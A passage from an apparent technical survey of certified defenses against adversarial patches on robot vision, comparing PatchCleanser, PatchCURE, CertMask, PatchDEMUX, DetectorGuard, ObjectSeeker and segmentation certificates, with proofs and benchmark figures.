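2. Otherwise, it takes each copy whose label differs from the most common one, adds each of the 36 masks to it in turn, and classifies the results. If all 36 results match the copy's own label, it returns that label.
3. If no such copy passes this test, it returns the most common label from the first round.

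Suppose a patch on a laptop makes the classifier label it "book" whenever the patch is visible. In the first round, 35 copies are labeled "book" and one is labeled "laptop". The patch is already hidden in the "laptop" copy, so adding a second mask doesn't change its label, and PatchCleanser returns "laptop". An attacker might design the patch to also get one copy labeled "cup", hoping that "cup" passes the test. But one of the second masks hides the patch in that copy and changes its label to "laptop", so "cup" fails.

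### Why the returned label is correct

The proof requires a covering mask set and a property called two-mask correctness: the classifier must label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks from the set. A pair may use the same mask twice, so this includes every single mask. The proof rests on the fact that once a mask hides the patch, the attacked image and the clean image are identical, pixel for pixel, and must get the same label. Each of the three outcomes is then safe:

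- If all the labels in the first round agree, they are correct, because one of them comes from a copy in which the patch is hidden.
- If a copy passes the test in the second round, one of its 36 results comes from an image in which the second mask hides the patch. That result is correct, and the others match it.
- If no copy passes, the most common label must be correct. Were it false, the copy whose first mask hides the patch would have disagreed with it and passed the test, since all of that copy's results are correct.

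Two-mask correctness therefore implies certified recovery. The argument doesn't depend on the classifier's internals, so the defense works with any network. To certify a test image, the defender classifies 36 copies with one mask and 630 copies with two different masks, and checks that all 666 labels match the true one. This is an offline certificate. A robot's own frames have no true labels and may already contain a patch, so the robot needs a run-time certificate instead.

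### PatchCleanser's results on ImageNet

In 2021, PatchCleanser with a vision transformer labelled 83.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same transformer without a defense. It certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the image. PatchGuard, the best earlier method in the comparison, labelled 54.6% of clean images correctly and certified 26.0%. Salman and colleagues' band classifiers, from the same year as PatchCleanser, certified about 38%. On ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet categories, PatchCleanser certified 96.4%.

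Certified accuracy is a lower bound, and accuracy under real attacks is somewhat higher. On 1,000 ImageNet images, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was 63.6%. A fairly light attack cut PatchCleanser's accuracy to 77.2% and the undefended transformer's to 1.7%. A stronger attack, with twice as many steps and ten patch positions instead of one, cut them to 69.9% and 0%.

Part of the performance comes from training. The developers blanked out two random 128 × 128 squares in each training image to teach the network to handle missing regions. This raised the certified accuracy of ResNet, a convolutional network, on ImageNet from 41.6% to 53.0%. The transformer handled masks well even without this training, and gained less than three percentage points from it.

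Certification gets harder as the patch grows. The table uses the approaching sheet from the band-voting example, and each row has its own set of 36 masks.

| Distance to the sheet | Patch side | Mask side | Share of image under one mask | Certified on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 32 pixels | 64 pixels | 8% | 62.1% |
| 0.5 m | 64 pixels | 90 pixels | 16% | 46.1% |
| 0.29 m | 112 pixels | 130 pixels | 34% | 20.5% |

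Band voting cannot certify anything in the last row. The decline may be less steep on a real robot, because the hazard and the sheet grow together in the image, whereas the objects in the ImageNet test stayed the same size. But the defender has to choose masks for the largest patch the robot might meet, or change them as the robot approaches.

Against two patches, PatchCleanser's first round applies every combination of two masks, and the certificate requires correct labels under every combination of four masks. On 500 ImageNet images, it certified 45.8% against two patches that each covered 1% of the image, compared with 63.2% against one patch that covered 2%.

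If a robot can stop safely, the first round may be enough. Minority Reports, an older defense, masks the image in the same way and raises an alert when the predictions differ, which gives certified alerting. With PatchCleanser's mask set, its certified share reached 74.3%, but this setting lowered its accuracy on clean images. At a clean accuracy of about 84%, both methods certified around 60%.

### Masking features instead of pixels

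PatchCleanser runs the whole network once for every masked copy. PatchGuard, from earlier in 2021, runs it only once because it masks the network's internal features instead of the image. This requires each feature to have a small receptive field, which is the part of the image that can affect it. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives (P + r − 1)/t, rounded up, as the maximum number of features that a patch P pixels wide can corrupt in each direction, where r is the width of each receptive field and t is the distance between neighbouring features, both in pixels. With P = 32, r = 17 and t = 8, the patch can corrupt at most a 6 × 6 block of features.

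To score a label, PatchGuard drops the block of features that supports it most strongly and adds up the rest. A patch can boost a false label only within one block, and the dropped block supports that label at least as strongly, so the false label ends up with no more support than the untouched features give it. The true label can lose both the features under the patch and a dropped block, and the image is certified if the true label would still win. Zhou and colleagues report a criticism of this strategy as "brittle" and add that the right block size for operation is hard to choose. The larger problem is that a network that combines only small pieces of an image is much less accurate, which is why accuracy on clean images is 54.6%.

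PatchCURE lets the defender choose a point between the two designs by splitting a network at some layer. The layers before the split have small receptive fields and run once. PatchCURE then applies PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking to the resulting features, so only the layers after the split run many times. PatchCleanser's proof still applies because a patch can change only a limited block of the feature map, and double masking protects the remaining layers against any change to such a block.

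Xiang and colleagues built one version of PatchCURE from the transformer ViT-B, which divides an image into a 14 × 14 grid of tiles, each 16 pixels wide. Because a transformer normally compares all its tiles in every layer, a patch on one tile can corrupt them all. In PatchCURE's early layers, each tile exchanges information only with the others in its column. A 32-pixel patch can therefore corrupt at most three of the 14 columns in those layers, and 12 masks, each three columns wide, would be enough to cover every possible patch position.

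Splitting the network before the first of its 12 layers gives PatchCleanser. If the split comes after the last layer, only a small final classifier runs repeatedly, so the whole defense is about as fast as an undefended network. Moving the split later saves computation but limits how well the network can combine distant parts of the image. Xiang and colleagues report that their fastest versions certify at least 18 percentage points more ImageNet images than earlier defenses of similar speed.

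### CertMask's single round

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, try to remove the second round. Their masks overlap more, so that at least k of them (6 in the main experiments) hide any given patch. The defense classifies each singly masked copy of the image. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. If they disagree and some label appears exactly k times, it returns that one. Otherwise, it returns the most common label. The idea is that if a patch fools the classifier on every copy where it is visible, exactly k correct labels remain.

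The theorems in *CertMask* are geometric. They establish when a mask covers a patch, how many masks are necessary for k-fold coverage, and that a simple tiling uses at most twice that number. They do not show that the voting rule returns the correct label, and it can fail. The rule returns a label with exactly k votes or, if there is none, the most common label. Suppose k is six, and the six masked copies of the image that hide the patch are labeled "laptop". If the patch changes the label of all but one of the other copies to "book", "laptop" has seven votes. No label then has exactly six, so the rule returns the most common label, "book". The coverage theorems do not rule out this pattern of votes. They also guarantee at least k covering masks, whereas the rule checks for exactly k votes.

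With a vision transformer on ImageNet and a 2% patch, Lyu and colleagues report 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy, 13.4 points above PatchCleanser. Clean accuracy is measured on unpatched images. They describe certified accuracy as the share of images for which a procedure verifies that no allowed patch changes the prediction, but they don't explain the procedure. They didn't obtain this figure by attacking the defense, so it isn't an empirical robustness result.

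One plausible reading is that the procedure checks whether the classifier labels every singly masked clean image correctly. That would prove certified alerting but not certified recovery, since at least one masked copy would keep the correct label under attack and any false label on another copy would cause a disagreement. If so, 75.5% should be compared with the 74.3% of Minority Reports, and the gain over PatchCleanser's 62.1% reflects a weaker guarantee.

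Lyu and colleagues' method also saves less computation than its scaling suggests. They emphasise that their cost grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's worst-case cost grows with the square of that number. For the 2% patch, their formula gives 1,176 masks, while PatchCleanser needs 36 classifications when all masked copies get the same label and at most 1,296 when they don't.

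A variant in *PatchCleanser* already needs only a number of classifications proportional to the number of masks, and it has a complete proof. It compares a candidate mask with a challenger mask, and when the two singly masked copies get different labels, it applies both masks together. If the resulting label matches the challenger's, the challenger becomes the new candidate. Otherwise, the challenger is discarded. A mask that hides the patch is never eliminated, because two-mask correctness guarantees that any image with that mask applied gets the correct label. With 36 masks, the procedure takes at most 71 classifications. It certifies exactly the same images as double masking but is slightly less accurate on clean images.

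### Several hazards in one picture

All of these methods return one label per image, but a kitchen counter may hold a knife, a laptop and a hot pan. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) handles such scenes with a multi-label classifier, which gives a separate yes or no for each category. It applies PatchCleanser to each category as a separate two-label problem. One run of the network on a masked copy gives the answers for all categories, so the extra categories add almost no computation.

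A category that is present and has a certified "yes" counts as a guaranteed true positive. Without certification, a present category counts as a miss and an absent one as a false alarm, since those are the worst cases. From these counts, Jacob and colleagues compute certified recall, the share of present categories that the classifier provably still reports, and certified precision, a lower bound on the share of reported categories that are really present.

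Treating the categories separately is too pessimistic if there is only one patch. Suppose a patch at the bottom left could hide the knife or the laptop, while only a patch near the top could hide the pan. None of the three is certified individually, but no single patch can hide all of them. Jacob and colleagues therefore record the vulnerable positions for each category and find the position where a patch would cause the most misses. In this example, at least one of the three hazards always remains on the list, but the guarantee doesn't specify which one, so a safety filter can't use it to protect a particular hazard.

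The evaluation used about 41,000 images from MS-COCO, a benchmark of everyday scenes with 80 categories. The defense used 36 masks against a patch covering 2% of the image. Average precision on clean images was 85.3%, compared with 91.1% without the defense. Certified average precision was 44.9%, or 41.8% without the analysis of patch positions. The table shows how precision falls as the threshold changes so that the classifier reports more of the categories present. Recall in each row is ordinary recall for the clean column and certified recall for the certified column.

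| Recall | Precision on clean images | Certified precision |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99.9% | 95.7% |
| 50% | 99.2% | 56.0% |
| 75% | 87.8% | 26.4% |

For a robot, missing a hazard is usually worse than raising a false alarm, so the last row is the most relevant. Even in that row, a quarter of the categories present have no guarantee, and under attack almost three quarters of the reported categories could be false. Cutting the number of masks from 36 to 16 lowered average precision by at most two points, so a robot with little computing power could use the smaller set.

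PatchDEMUX certifies that a category is present, not how many objects belong to it or where they are. If an image contains two knives and a patch hides one, the label "knife" is still correct. A filter that has to steer the robot around both knives needs certified object detection.

### Yes-or-no answers from a vision-language model

PatchCleanser's proof applies to any function that assigns an image one of a fixed set of labels, and a vision-language model can serve as such a function. The system prompts the model with a fixed question, such as "Is a blade visible? Answer yes or no", and converts the reply to a yes or no label by a fixed rule. An unreadable reply can count as "yes" as a precaution. The system then repeats the question for each masked copy and applies the two rounds as before. If the label is correct for a clean image under every pair of masks, no allowed patch can change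 the final label for that scene.

The proof also requires the model to give identical answers to identical images. Vision-language models often choose their words partly at random, which would break the step in which the attacked and clean images become the same picture. The system must therefore turn off the randomness and keep the question fixed, or at least independent of anything the attacker can influence. Several hazards can share one prompt if the model fills in a fixed list of yes-or-no fields. Each field is then a label that depends only on the image, as in PatchDEMUX.

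If only missed hazards matter, a simpler rule is to report a blade whenever the model answers "yes" for any masked copy. If the model answers "yes" for a clean image under each mask on its own, it will still answer "yes" under attack for the copy whose mask covers the patch. This rule needs only one round of masking and no pairs of masks. However, one mistaken "yes" causes a false alarm, so an attacker can easily trigger a report of a blade that isn't there.

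Free text has no comparable guarantee. A rule can reduce different wordings, such as "a knife near the sink" and "a kitchen knife on the counter", to "blade present: yes", much as Seferis and colleagues' oracle does. The certificate then covers only that label, so a patch could still change "near the sink" to "in the drawer", or add a claim that the knife is a toy. If the object names in Brunke and colleagues' filter were certified labels, and its language model had no other input from the camera, the certificate would protect the constraints too. If the prompt also included a free-text scene description, a patch could change the constraints by altering that description.

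*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a related defense for models that produce robot motions directly. Two masked copies of a frame almost never lead to exactly the same motion, so the defense checks whether actions are close instead of whether labels agree. It uses clean runs to measure how much each second mask normally changes the action chosen under each first mask, and then measures later changes for that pair of masks relative to this amount. A separate set of clean runs sets one threshold for all pairs. With 99 runs and a permitted rejection rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest of the runs' scores. At run time, the defense certifies the action from a singly masked copy only if no second mask changes it by more than the threshold.

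For any patch within the size limit, one of the second masks hides the patch, so a certified action is close to one the model would have chosen for the clean image under the same two masks. But the action for the clean image may itself be dangerous, particularly if the masks hid the hazard. Lu and colleagues' proof that the robot completes its task requires an added condition on how well it performs with doubly masked images. They tested the defense in simulation and on real robots, with vision-language-action models. Those experiments concern the consistency of motions, so they don't show how reliably a vision-language model would answer questions about hazards in masked images.

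### Hazards smaller than the mask

For every patch-sized region of the image, a covering mask set includes a mask that hides the whole region. If a hazard such as a blade is no larger than the allowed patch, at least one mask covers it completely. With that mask applied, the classifier receives only the surroundings, so it will probably output "no blade", and the certificate fails.

No defense that works from a single image could do better for hazards this small, since an attacker can lay the printed sheet over the knife. But masking also loses hazards that are too large for the patch to cover. Two neighbouring PatchCleanser masks together hide a block 97 pixels wide and 64 pixels high. Wherever an object lies, one such block completely covers it if it is no more than 65 pixels wide and 32 pixels high, even though the patch measures only 32 × 32.

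If the patch is an 18 cm sheet, like the one in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and appears 32 pixels wide, a 20 cm knife at the same distance is about 36 pixels long. Two masks can then hide any object up to roughly 37 cm wide and 18 cm high. Moving the camera closer or using a sharper one doesn't help, because the sheet and the knife both grow in pixels by the same proportion.

The benchmark results fit this explanation. *PatchCleanser* reports that certified accuracy on ImageNet generally rises with object size. Certified accuracy also varies widely between categories, from 100% for hamsters to 4% for screens, and object size explains only part of this variation. Jacob and colleagues attribute much of the gap between clean and certified performance on MS-COCO to masks that hide objects, since many objects in those images are small.

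Using more masks narrows the gap, because each mask can be closer in size to the patch. With 32-pixel masks at all 37,249 positions, a single mask could no longer cover the 36-pixel knife, but two neighbouring masks still could. Pairs of masks don't matter under the rule that reports a blade after any "yes", so the knife could be certified if the model recognised it from the few pixels that each mask left visible.

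## Certified object detection and segmentation

A barrier function needs a hazard's position as well as its label, so a detector's bounding boxes need certificates too. Median smoothing bounds those boxes, but only for changes far weaker than a patch. Two defenses from the same group at Princeton University, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, certify detectors against patches. DetectorGuard raises an alert when a box seems to be missing, while ObjectSeeker tries to recover it.

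### An alert for missing boxes

Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, paired two models with opposite strengths. An ordinary detector draws accurate boxes, but a patch can easily make it miss objects. A classifier with small receptive fields, like the one in PatchGuard, resists patches but makes many mistakes. DetectorGuard uses the classifier only to check the detector:

1. A network whose features each depend on 33 × 33 pixels turns the image into a grid of 48 × 48 features. A window of 8 × 8 features slides over the grid, and the classifier scores each window for every object category and for "background".
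2. Each grid location adds up the scores of all the windows that contain it. If the highest total for any object category exceeds a threshold, the location gets a mark. The marks form an objectness map, which records where objects are but not what they are.
3. The ordinary detector runs on the same image. DetectorGuard erases all the marks inside its boxes, since those boxes explain them.
4. If the remaining marks include a dense cluster, DetectorGuard raises an alert. Otherwise, it returns the ordinary detector's boxes.

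The classifier overlooks many real objects, so the defense keeps a box even in an area the classifier has not marked. The classifier's misses therefore do not lower accuracy on clean images. On PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 object categories, average precision fell only from 92.9% to 92.4% when Xiang and Mittal added the defense to the detector YOLOv4.

The certificate relies on the map alone because it assumes that the patch completely controls the ordinary detector. The classifier replaces negative scores with zero before summing them, so a patch trying to erase marks can at most reduce the scores of the features it touches to zero. For a 32 × 32 patch, these features form a block of at most 8 × 8. The certification procedure zeroes the affected scores and recomputes the map for every patch position. An object is certified if the ordinary detector finds it on the clean image and a dense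 cluster of marks remains inside its true box for every patch position. This guarantee, called certified alerting, means that under attack either some reported box overlaps the object, or the cluster remains and DetectorGuard raises an alert.

A poor overlapping box can still satisfy the guarantee. If a patch made the detector draw a false "chair" box across a laptop, that box would erase the laptop's marks and prevent the alert.

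DetectorGuard's certified recall is the share of objects with a certificate, where an alert counts as a detection. With 32 × 32 patches on 416 × 416 images, and with YOLOv4 set to find 80% of VOC objects on clean images, certified recall was 24.6% for patches far from the object, 18.6% for patches close to it, and 7.5% for patches on it. When Xiang and Mittal simulated a detector that makes no mistakes on clean images, certified recall for far patches rose only to 28.6%, so the main limitation is the objectness map rather than the detector.

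Lowering the threshold for a mark would certify more objects but cause more false alerts. At the chosen setting, DetectorGuard with YOLOv4 already raised an alert on 4.0% of clean VOC images. At ten frames a second, that would average one false alert every 2.5 seconds, making a robot that stopped at each one nearly unusable.

### Detecting objects with half the image hidden

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) drops the weak classifier and runs the detector itself on masked images. It draws k vertical and k horizontal lines across the image, evenly spaced. Each line divides the image into two parts, and the defense runs an ordinary detector on each part with the other masked. This gives 4k masked images, or 120 at the default of k = 30.

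If a printed sheet lies to the left of a laptop, a mask with its edge along a vertical line between them hides the sheet and leaves the whole laptop visible. If the sheet lies on the laptop, any mask that hides the sheet also hides part of the laptop, and the detector must recognise the laptop from the part still visible. The detector can use different masks for different objects.

PatchCleanser's masks have to match the size of the patch, but ObjectSeeker's lines don't depend on the patch's size or shape. Only ObjectSeeker's offline certificate depends on the patch's size and shape. This suits a robot, because the patch on a sheet looks larger as the robot approaches it.

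A laptop may appear in dozens of the masked images, sometimes whole and sometimes as a fragment. Reporting every box would ruin precision, so ObjectSeeker prunes them:

1. It runs the detector on the original image. The resulting boxes are the base boxes, and an attacker may control all of them.
2. It discards a box from a masked image if a base box with the same label covers more than a share τ of it. The default is τ = 0.6.
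3. It groups the remaining boxes, joining two when one covers at least about 90% of the other, and replaces each group with its union.
4. It returns the base boxes and the merged boxes.

On a clean image, the base boxes usually account for nearly all the boxes from the masked images, so the output is close to that of the ordinary detector. Under a hiding attack, the laptop has no base box, so its boxes from the masked images remain in the output.

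### A lower bound on the part of the object that a box covers

An attacker can exploit pruning by using the patch to create a base box that covers just enough of a good box to get that box discarded, while covering as little of the object as possible. Xiang and colleagues proved a limit on this damage in terms of intersection over area (IoA), the share of the true object's box that a predicted box covers.

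Let b_gt be the true box and b_m a box that the detector finds in a masked image where the mask hides the whole patch. Since that masked image is the same with and without the attack, the attacker can't remove b_m. Write |b| for the area of a box in pixels. The claim is that the final output always contains a box whose IoA is at least

L = (τ|b_m| − |b_m outside b_gt|) / |b_gt|

The proof follows b_m through the pruning steps:

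- Suppose a base box b_b causes ObjectSeeker to discard b_m. Then b_b covers more than τ|b_m| pixels of b_m. Some of these pixels may lie outside the true object, but at most |b_m outside b_gt| of them. The others lie inside b_gt, so b_b covers more than τ|b_m| − |b_m outside b_gt| pixels of the object. Dividing by |b_gt| gives L. The base box stays in the output.
- Suppose ObjectSeeker keeps b_m. This box covers |b_m| − |b_m outside b_gt| pixels of the object, which is at least as many because τ is at most 1.
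- Merging b_m with other boxes can only enlarge it, so its IoA can't fall.

For example, suppose the true box has 10,000 pixels and the masked-image box has 6,000, of which 500 lie outside the true box. The masked-image box then covers 5,500 pixels of the object, an IoA of 0.55. With τ = 0.6, the bound is (0.6 × 6,000 − 500)/10,000 = 0.31. In the worst case, the attacker's base box covers only 3,600 pixels of the masked-image box, including all 500 outside the true box.

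To certify an object, the procedure searches, for each allowed patch position, for a mask that hides the patch and still yields a box with L above a chosen threshold T. If any position has no such mask, the object gets no certificate.

### Certified recall by patch position

Xiang and colleagues evaluated the defense against a square patch that covers 1% of the image. They classed a patch as overlapping an object if any of its pixels fell inside the object's box, far if the gap exceeded 10% of the image's height and width, and close otherwise. The table gives their results for YOLOR, a fast one-stage detector, with T = 0. The detector's settings give 80% recall on clean VOC images and 60% on clean MS-COCO images.

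| Benchmark and defense | Average precision, clean images | Certified recall, far | Certified recall, close | Certified recall, overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, ObjectSeeker | 92.9% | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| VOC, ObjectSeeker ignoring labels | 93.2% | 61.9% | 49.8% | 21.5% |
| VOC, DetectorGuard | 93.0% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| COCO, ObjectSeeker | 69.3% | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| COCO, ObjectSeeker ignoring labels | 69.8% | 44.6% | 31.8% | 18.1% |
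| COCO, DetectorGuard | 69.6% | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

DetectorGuard's VOC figures are higher here than in its own evaluation, even though the patch is larger. The two evaluations used different detectors and defined the patch positions differently.

Without any defense, YOLOR's average precision was 94.3% on VOC and 70.3% on COCO, so ObjectSeeker lowers it by roughly one percentage point. ObjectSeeker's precision is slightly below the undefended detector's in the range above 85% and otherwise similar. Without the pruning step, its precision is very low. ObjectSeeker never raises alerts, whereas DetectorGuard raised false alerts on 5.2% of clean VOC images and 2.4% of clean COCO images in this comparison.

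The last column matters most for a robot, because someone who wants to hide a hazard can usually put the sheet on it. Xiang and colleagues found that certified recall against patches at all positions equaled recall against overlapping patches, since those are the hardest case. A defender who can't rule out any position therefore has a guarantee for only 18.0% of VOC objects and 15.5% of COCO objects. Using a Swin-based Mask R-CNN as the detector instead gave 22.5% and 11.7%.

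Small objects account for part of this. In VOC, 9.7% of objects are smaller than the 1% patch, which can cover them completely, and in COCO 47.2% are. But most of the uncertified VOC objects are larger than the patch. The masks also hide much more of an object than the patch does when the patch lies in the middle of it. Suppose a laptop fills 200 × 200 pixels of a 640 × 480 image and a 55 × 55 patch sits at its centre. The patch covers only 8% of the laptop, but the best mask that hides the patch leaves visible a strip at most 72 pixels wide along one side, or 36% of the laptop.

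When Xiang and colleagues increased the patch from 1% to 10% of the image, certified recall barely changed for far and close patches, which don't touch the object, but gradually fell for patches that overlap it. Changing the patch's shape made little difference, even for strips 16 times as long as they were wide.

Defending against two patches requires masks that cover both. In a small test on 200 VOC images, Xiang and colleagues combined every pair of masks from a set of 40 and assumed two patches that each covered 0.5% of the image. Certified recall was 51.7% for far patches, 24.6% for close ones and 5.1% for overlapping ones. Average precision on clean images stayed at 94.4%. To save time, they checked only one in 2,500 possible pairs of patch positions. An unchecked pair might still make the detector miss an object they had counted as certified, so these figures are optimistic estimates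 of certified recall, not proven values.

### When any overlap counts as a detection

All the certified recall figures above use T = 0, which accepts a box that covers any part of the object. With τ = 0.6, L is positive whenever more than 40% of the masked-image box lies on the object. A 100-pixel box at the corner of a 10,000-pixel laptop would qualify if 41 of its pixels lay on the laptop, even though L would be only 0.0001.

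Results on KITTI, a benchmark of street scenes, show how lenient this standard is. With YOLOR set to a clean recall of 80%, ObjectSeeker's certified recall for far patches was 82.3%. Certified recall is higher here, even though it must hold under attack, because it requires only some overlap, while clean recall requires an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5.

Xiang and colleagues chose T = 0 for a fair comparison with DetectorGuard, which can't certify anything stronger. They acknowledge that a robot moving among large obstacles may need a higher threshold. Certified recall falls as T rises. It stays fairly stable for far and close patches until T is large, but drops much sooner for overlapping patches, because the attacker can cover the middle of the object and leave only thin strips visible.

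At the default settings, T can't usefully go beyond 0.6. L equals τ only when the masked-image box matches the true box exactly. A box that is too small or extends beyond the object lowers L. A higher τ would raise this limit, but ObjectSeeker would then discard fewer duplicates and lose precision on clean images.

Averaged over all T from 0 to 1, certified recall on VOC with YOLOR was 34.5% for far patches, 25.7% for close ones and 4.35% for overlapping ones. If recall for far patches stayed at 58.9% up to T = 0.6 and then dropped to zero, the average would be 35.3%, so the real curve must be nearly that flat. The same calculation for overlapping patches would give 10.8%, well above the actual 4.35%, so their certified recall averages only about 7% within the usable range of T. The size of the keep-out zone that a given IoA can justify depends on the object's shape and distance.

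IoA also sets no upper limit on the size of the box, so a box that covers the whole image has an IoA of 1 with every object that shares its label. Xiang and colleagues point out that this removes the formal difference between certified recovery and certified alerting. A system like DetectorGuard could satisfy the definition of recovery by replacing each alert with one whole-image box for each category. A robot that received these boxes would have to treat everything in view as a hazard, and would probably stop just as it would after an alert.

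A variant of ObjectSeeker certifies IoU instead, which also penalises boxes that are too large. It applies a stricter pruning rule to boxes that lie well away from the edge of the mask. Let A be the part of the true box that the masked-image box misses, B the part that it covers, and C the part of the masked-image box outside the object. If a second box replaces this box because their IoU exceeds τ, the second box's IoU with the true box is at least

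(τB − (1 − τ)C) / (A + B + C)

In the worst case, the second box keeps all C wrong pixels and drops as many of the B correct ones as the rule allows. If τ = 0.8 and the masked-image box misses 1,000 of an object's 10,000 pixels and includes 500 pixels outside the object, the bound is 7,100/10,500, or about 0.68.

With a required IoU of 0.5, YOLOR's certified recall was 48.3% on VOC and 37.8% on COCO, and average precision fell almost no further. These results hold only for far patches. If the patch is on or near the object, the masks that hide it often cut into the object too, leaving fragments that overlap each other too little for this kind of pruning. Xiang and colleagues say certifying IoU is much harder for close and overlapping patches. For the patches most likely to hide a hazard, ObjectSeeker therefore guarantees some overlap but does not limit the size of the box.

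### Certifying pixels instead of boxes

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, such as "laptop" or "table", so a certificate can apply to individual pixels. This suits filters like the one by Brunke and colleagues, which builds its map of hazards from image segments. In *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) presented what they believe is the first certified defense against patches for this task.

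A segmentation network has to label the hidden pixels as well as the visible ones. The defense therefore fills in each masked image before segmenting it, using an inpainting network that generates plausible content for the hidden areas from the visible ones. If the mask hides the whole patch, the patch can't affect the filled-in image. The method works with any segmentation network and needs no retraining.

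For certified alerting, each mask is a strip that runs from the top of the image to the bottom, and the strips form a covering mask set. The defense segments the original image and every filled-in copy, and a pixel passes if it gets the same label in all of them. If a pixel passes on both the clean image and the attacked image, it has the same label in both, because one mask hides the patch and the filled-in copy for that mask is identical in the two cases. If a pixel fails on the attacked image, the defense raises an alert for that pixel.

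For certified recovery, the defense divides the image into columns as wide as the patch. It makes five copies, each showing every fifth column and hiding the others. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it affects at most two copies. If a pixel gets the same label in all five copies of the clean image, it keeps that label in at least three under attack, and a majority vote returns the same result. The drawback is that the inpainting network has to fill in about 80% of each copy.

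The table shows results for BEiT-B, a transformer, on ADE20K, a benchmark with 150 classes. A class is large if it fills, on average, more than 20% of the area of the images in which it appears. The large classes include roads, buildings and the sky.

| Measure | Alerting, 1% patch | Recovery, 0.5% patch |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels both correct and certified | 63.6% | 46.2% |
| Certified recall, average over large classes | 57.3% | 41.3% |
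| Certified recall, average over all classes | 32.6% | 13.0% |
| Mean IoU on clean images | 53.1% | 24.9% |
| False alerts, share of correctly labelled pixels | 20.0% | None |

The share of certified pixels overstates how useful the defence is for hazard detection, because large surfaces contribute most of the pixels. The average over all classes gives a cup as much weight as a wall, and for recovery it is only 13.0%. Recovery also cuts mean IoU, the usual measure of segmentation quality, to less than half its undefended value. Alerting leaves the segmentation unchanged but raises false alerts on a fifth of the correctly labelled pixels. If a filter treated those pixels as possible hazards, much of the workspace would be off limits even without an attack.

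A comparison by Yatsura and colleagues shows that a segmentation can be practically useless even when many of its pixels are correct and certified. They adapted Levine and Feizi's band voting to segmentation and tested it with another transformer on 200 images. Without inpainting, 28.0% of pixels were correct and certified, but mean IoU was only 0.4%. Inpainting raised the certified share to 45.0% and mean IoU to 9.1%, and the columns spread across the image raised them to 47.1% and 19.1%.

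Pixel certificates do have an advantage over box certificates, because they identify which parts of an object stay labeled. Each certified pixel keeps its label under every allowed patch, so all of them keep their labels at the same time. If 70% of a laptop's pixels have a recovery certificate, the defended output still marks those pixels as "laptop" under attack. An IoA of 0.31 doesn't determine which 31% of the object the reported box covers.

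The certificates don't cover the labels of uncertified pixels. An attacker might change any of these labels to "laptop", so the defended output could show a laptop much larger than the real one, or several laptops. Yatsura and colleagues therefore could not give a useful lower bound on precision or mean IoU, and left the problem to future work.

### False boxes and false labels

Certified detectors have the same gap, because they guarantee only that an attacker can't remove certain boxes, not that an attacker can't add them. DetectorGuard accepts any box from the ordinary detector, even where the objectness map is empty. ObjectSeeker gives an attacker more opportunities to add a box than an undefended detector does, because it combines boxes from 121 images. A false box in one of them reaches the output unless a base box with the same label already accounts for it. ObjectSeeker's confidence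 threshold for boxes from masked images makes this attack harder, but not provably impossible.

Xiang and Mittal suggest running a patch-resistant classifier on the contents of each reported box and deleting the box if the classifier labels them "background". This should work when the patch fills only a small part of the false box. If the patch fills most of it, the box may remain, but it would at least mark a real object, the printed sheet. They present this as an empirical defense, without proof. It also creates a new risk for a robot, because the defense would delete a real hazard's box if the classifier mistook the hazard for background.

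*DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) defends against both kinds of attack, but without a proof. It uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to redraw the whole picture, then replaces the parts of the original that differ most from the new version, assuming the patch is among them. This reduced the success rate of attacks that create false objects without aiming for a particular label to 24.8%. Ma and colleagues criticise ObjectSeeker for handling only one patch per image, but their own defense offers no certificate, so their results don't settle whether a newer certified detector has surpassed ObjectSeeker. ObjectSeeker's 2022 figures are therefore best treated as a reference point, not as the current limit.

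DetectorGuard can't certify labels, because its objectness map discards the categories. Xiang and Mittal argue that hiding an object is a more basic threat than changing its label, since a car that mistakes another car for a pedestrian can still stop. That argument is reasonable for collision avoidance, but not for semantic constraints, which depend on the label.

The standard version of ObjectSeeker certifies labels, and its certified recall is about three percentage points lower than that of the version that ignores them. In the standard version, only a base box with the same label can cause ObjectSeeker to discard a box. If a patch makes the detector report the laptop as a book, the "laptop" box from a masked image stays in the output beside the false "book" box. A filter that applied the limits for both labels would keep the constraint against carrying water over the laptop.

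These guarantees help only if the filter uses the whole list of boxes. ObjectSeeker's certificate guarantees that the list includes a box overlapping the real obstacle, but not that this box ranks first, so it would not protect a system like AEGIS, which keeps only the most confident box.

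## Certificates a robot can check while it runs

ObjectSeeker certifies 18.0% of the labelled objects in VOC against a patch at any position. Computing that figure requires a clean photograph of each object and the true box around it. A deployed robot's camera frame may already contain a patch, and nobody has drawn a box around a laptop on the counter. The figure is an average over a benchmark, so the robot can't use it to tell whether that laptop is one of the protected objects.

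A run-time certificate has to work from the current frame alone. The methods below provide one for image labels and, in a weaker sense, for a robot policy's actions, but none certifies bounding boxes.

### Working back to the clean image

The robot can't see the clean image I, but it can bound how I differs from the frame I′. If a single patch turned I into I′, the two differ only inside one patch-sized region, and repainting that region could turn I′ back into I. So if I′ is in A(I), then I is also in A(I′).

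Yatsura and colleagues used this symmetry to propose a run-time certificate, and *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) builds on it for image labels. If a defense provably gives the same label to every image in A(I′), it gives that label to the clean image too. This guarantees that no patch has changed the label, without determining whether a patch is present. The argument assumes that every frame is a clean image with at most one patch, no larger than the allowed size.

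Band voting can provide such a certificate, but it requires a large lead in the clean image. In the earlier example with 224 bands, the winning label needs a lead of more than 100 votes in the frame the robot sees. A patch in that frame may already have cut the lead by 100, so for the certificate to hold under every attack, the lead in the clean image must exceed 200. That requires at least 201 of the 224 bands to vote for the winning label.

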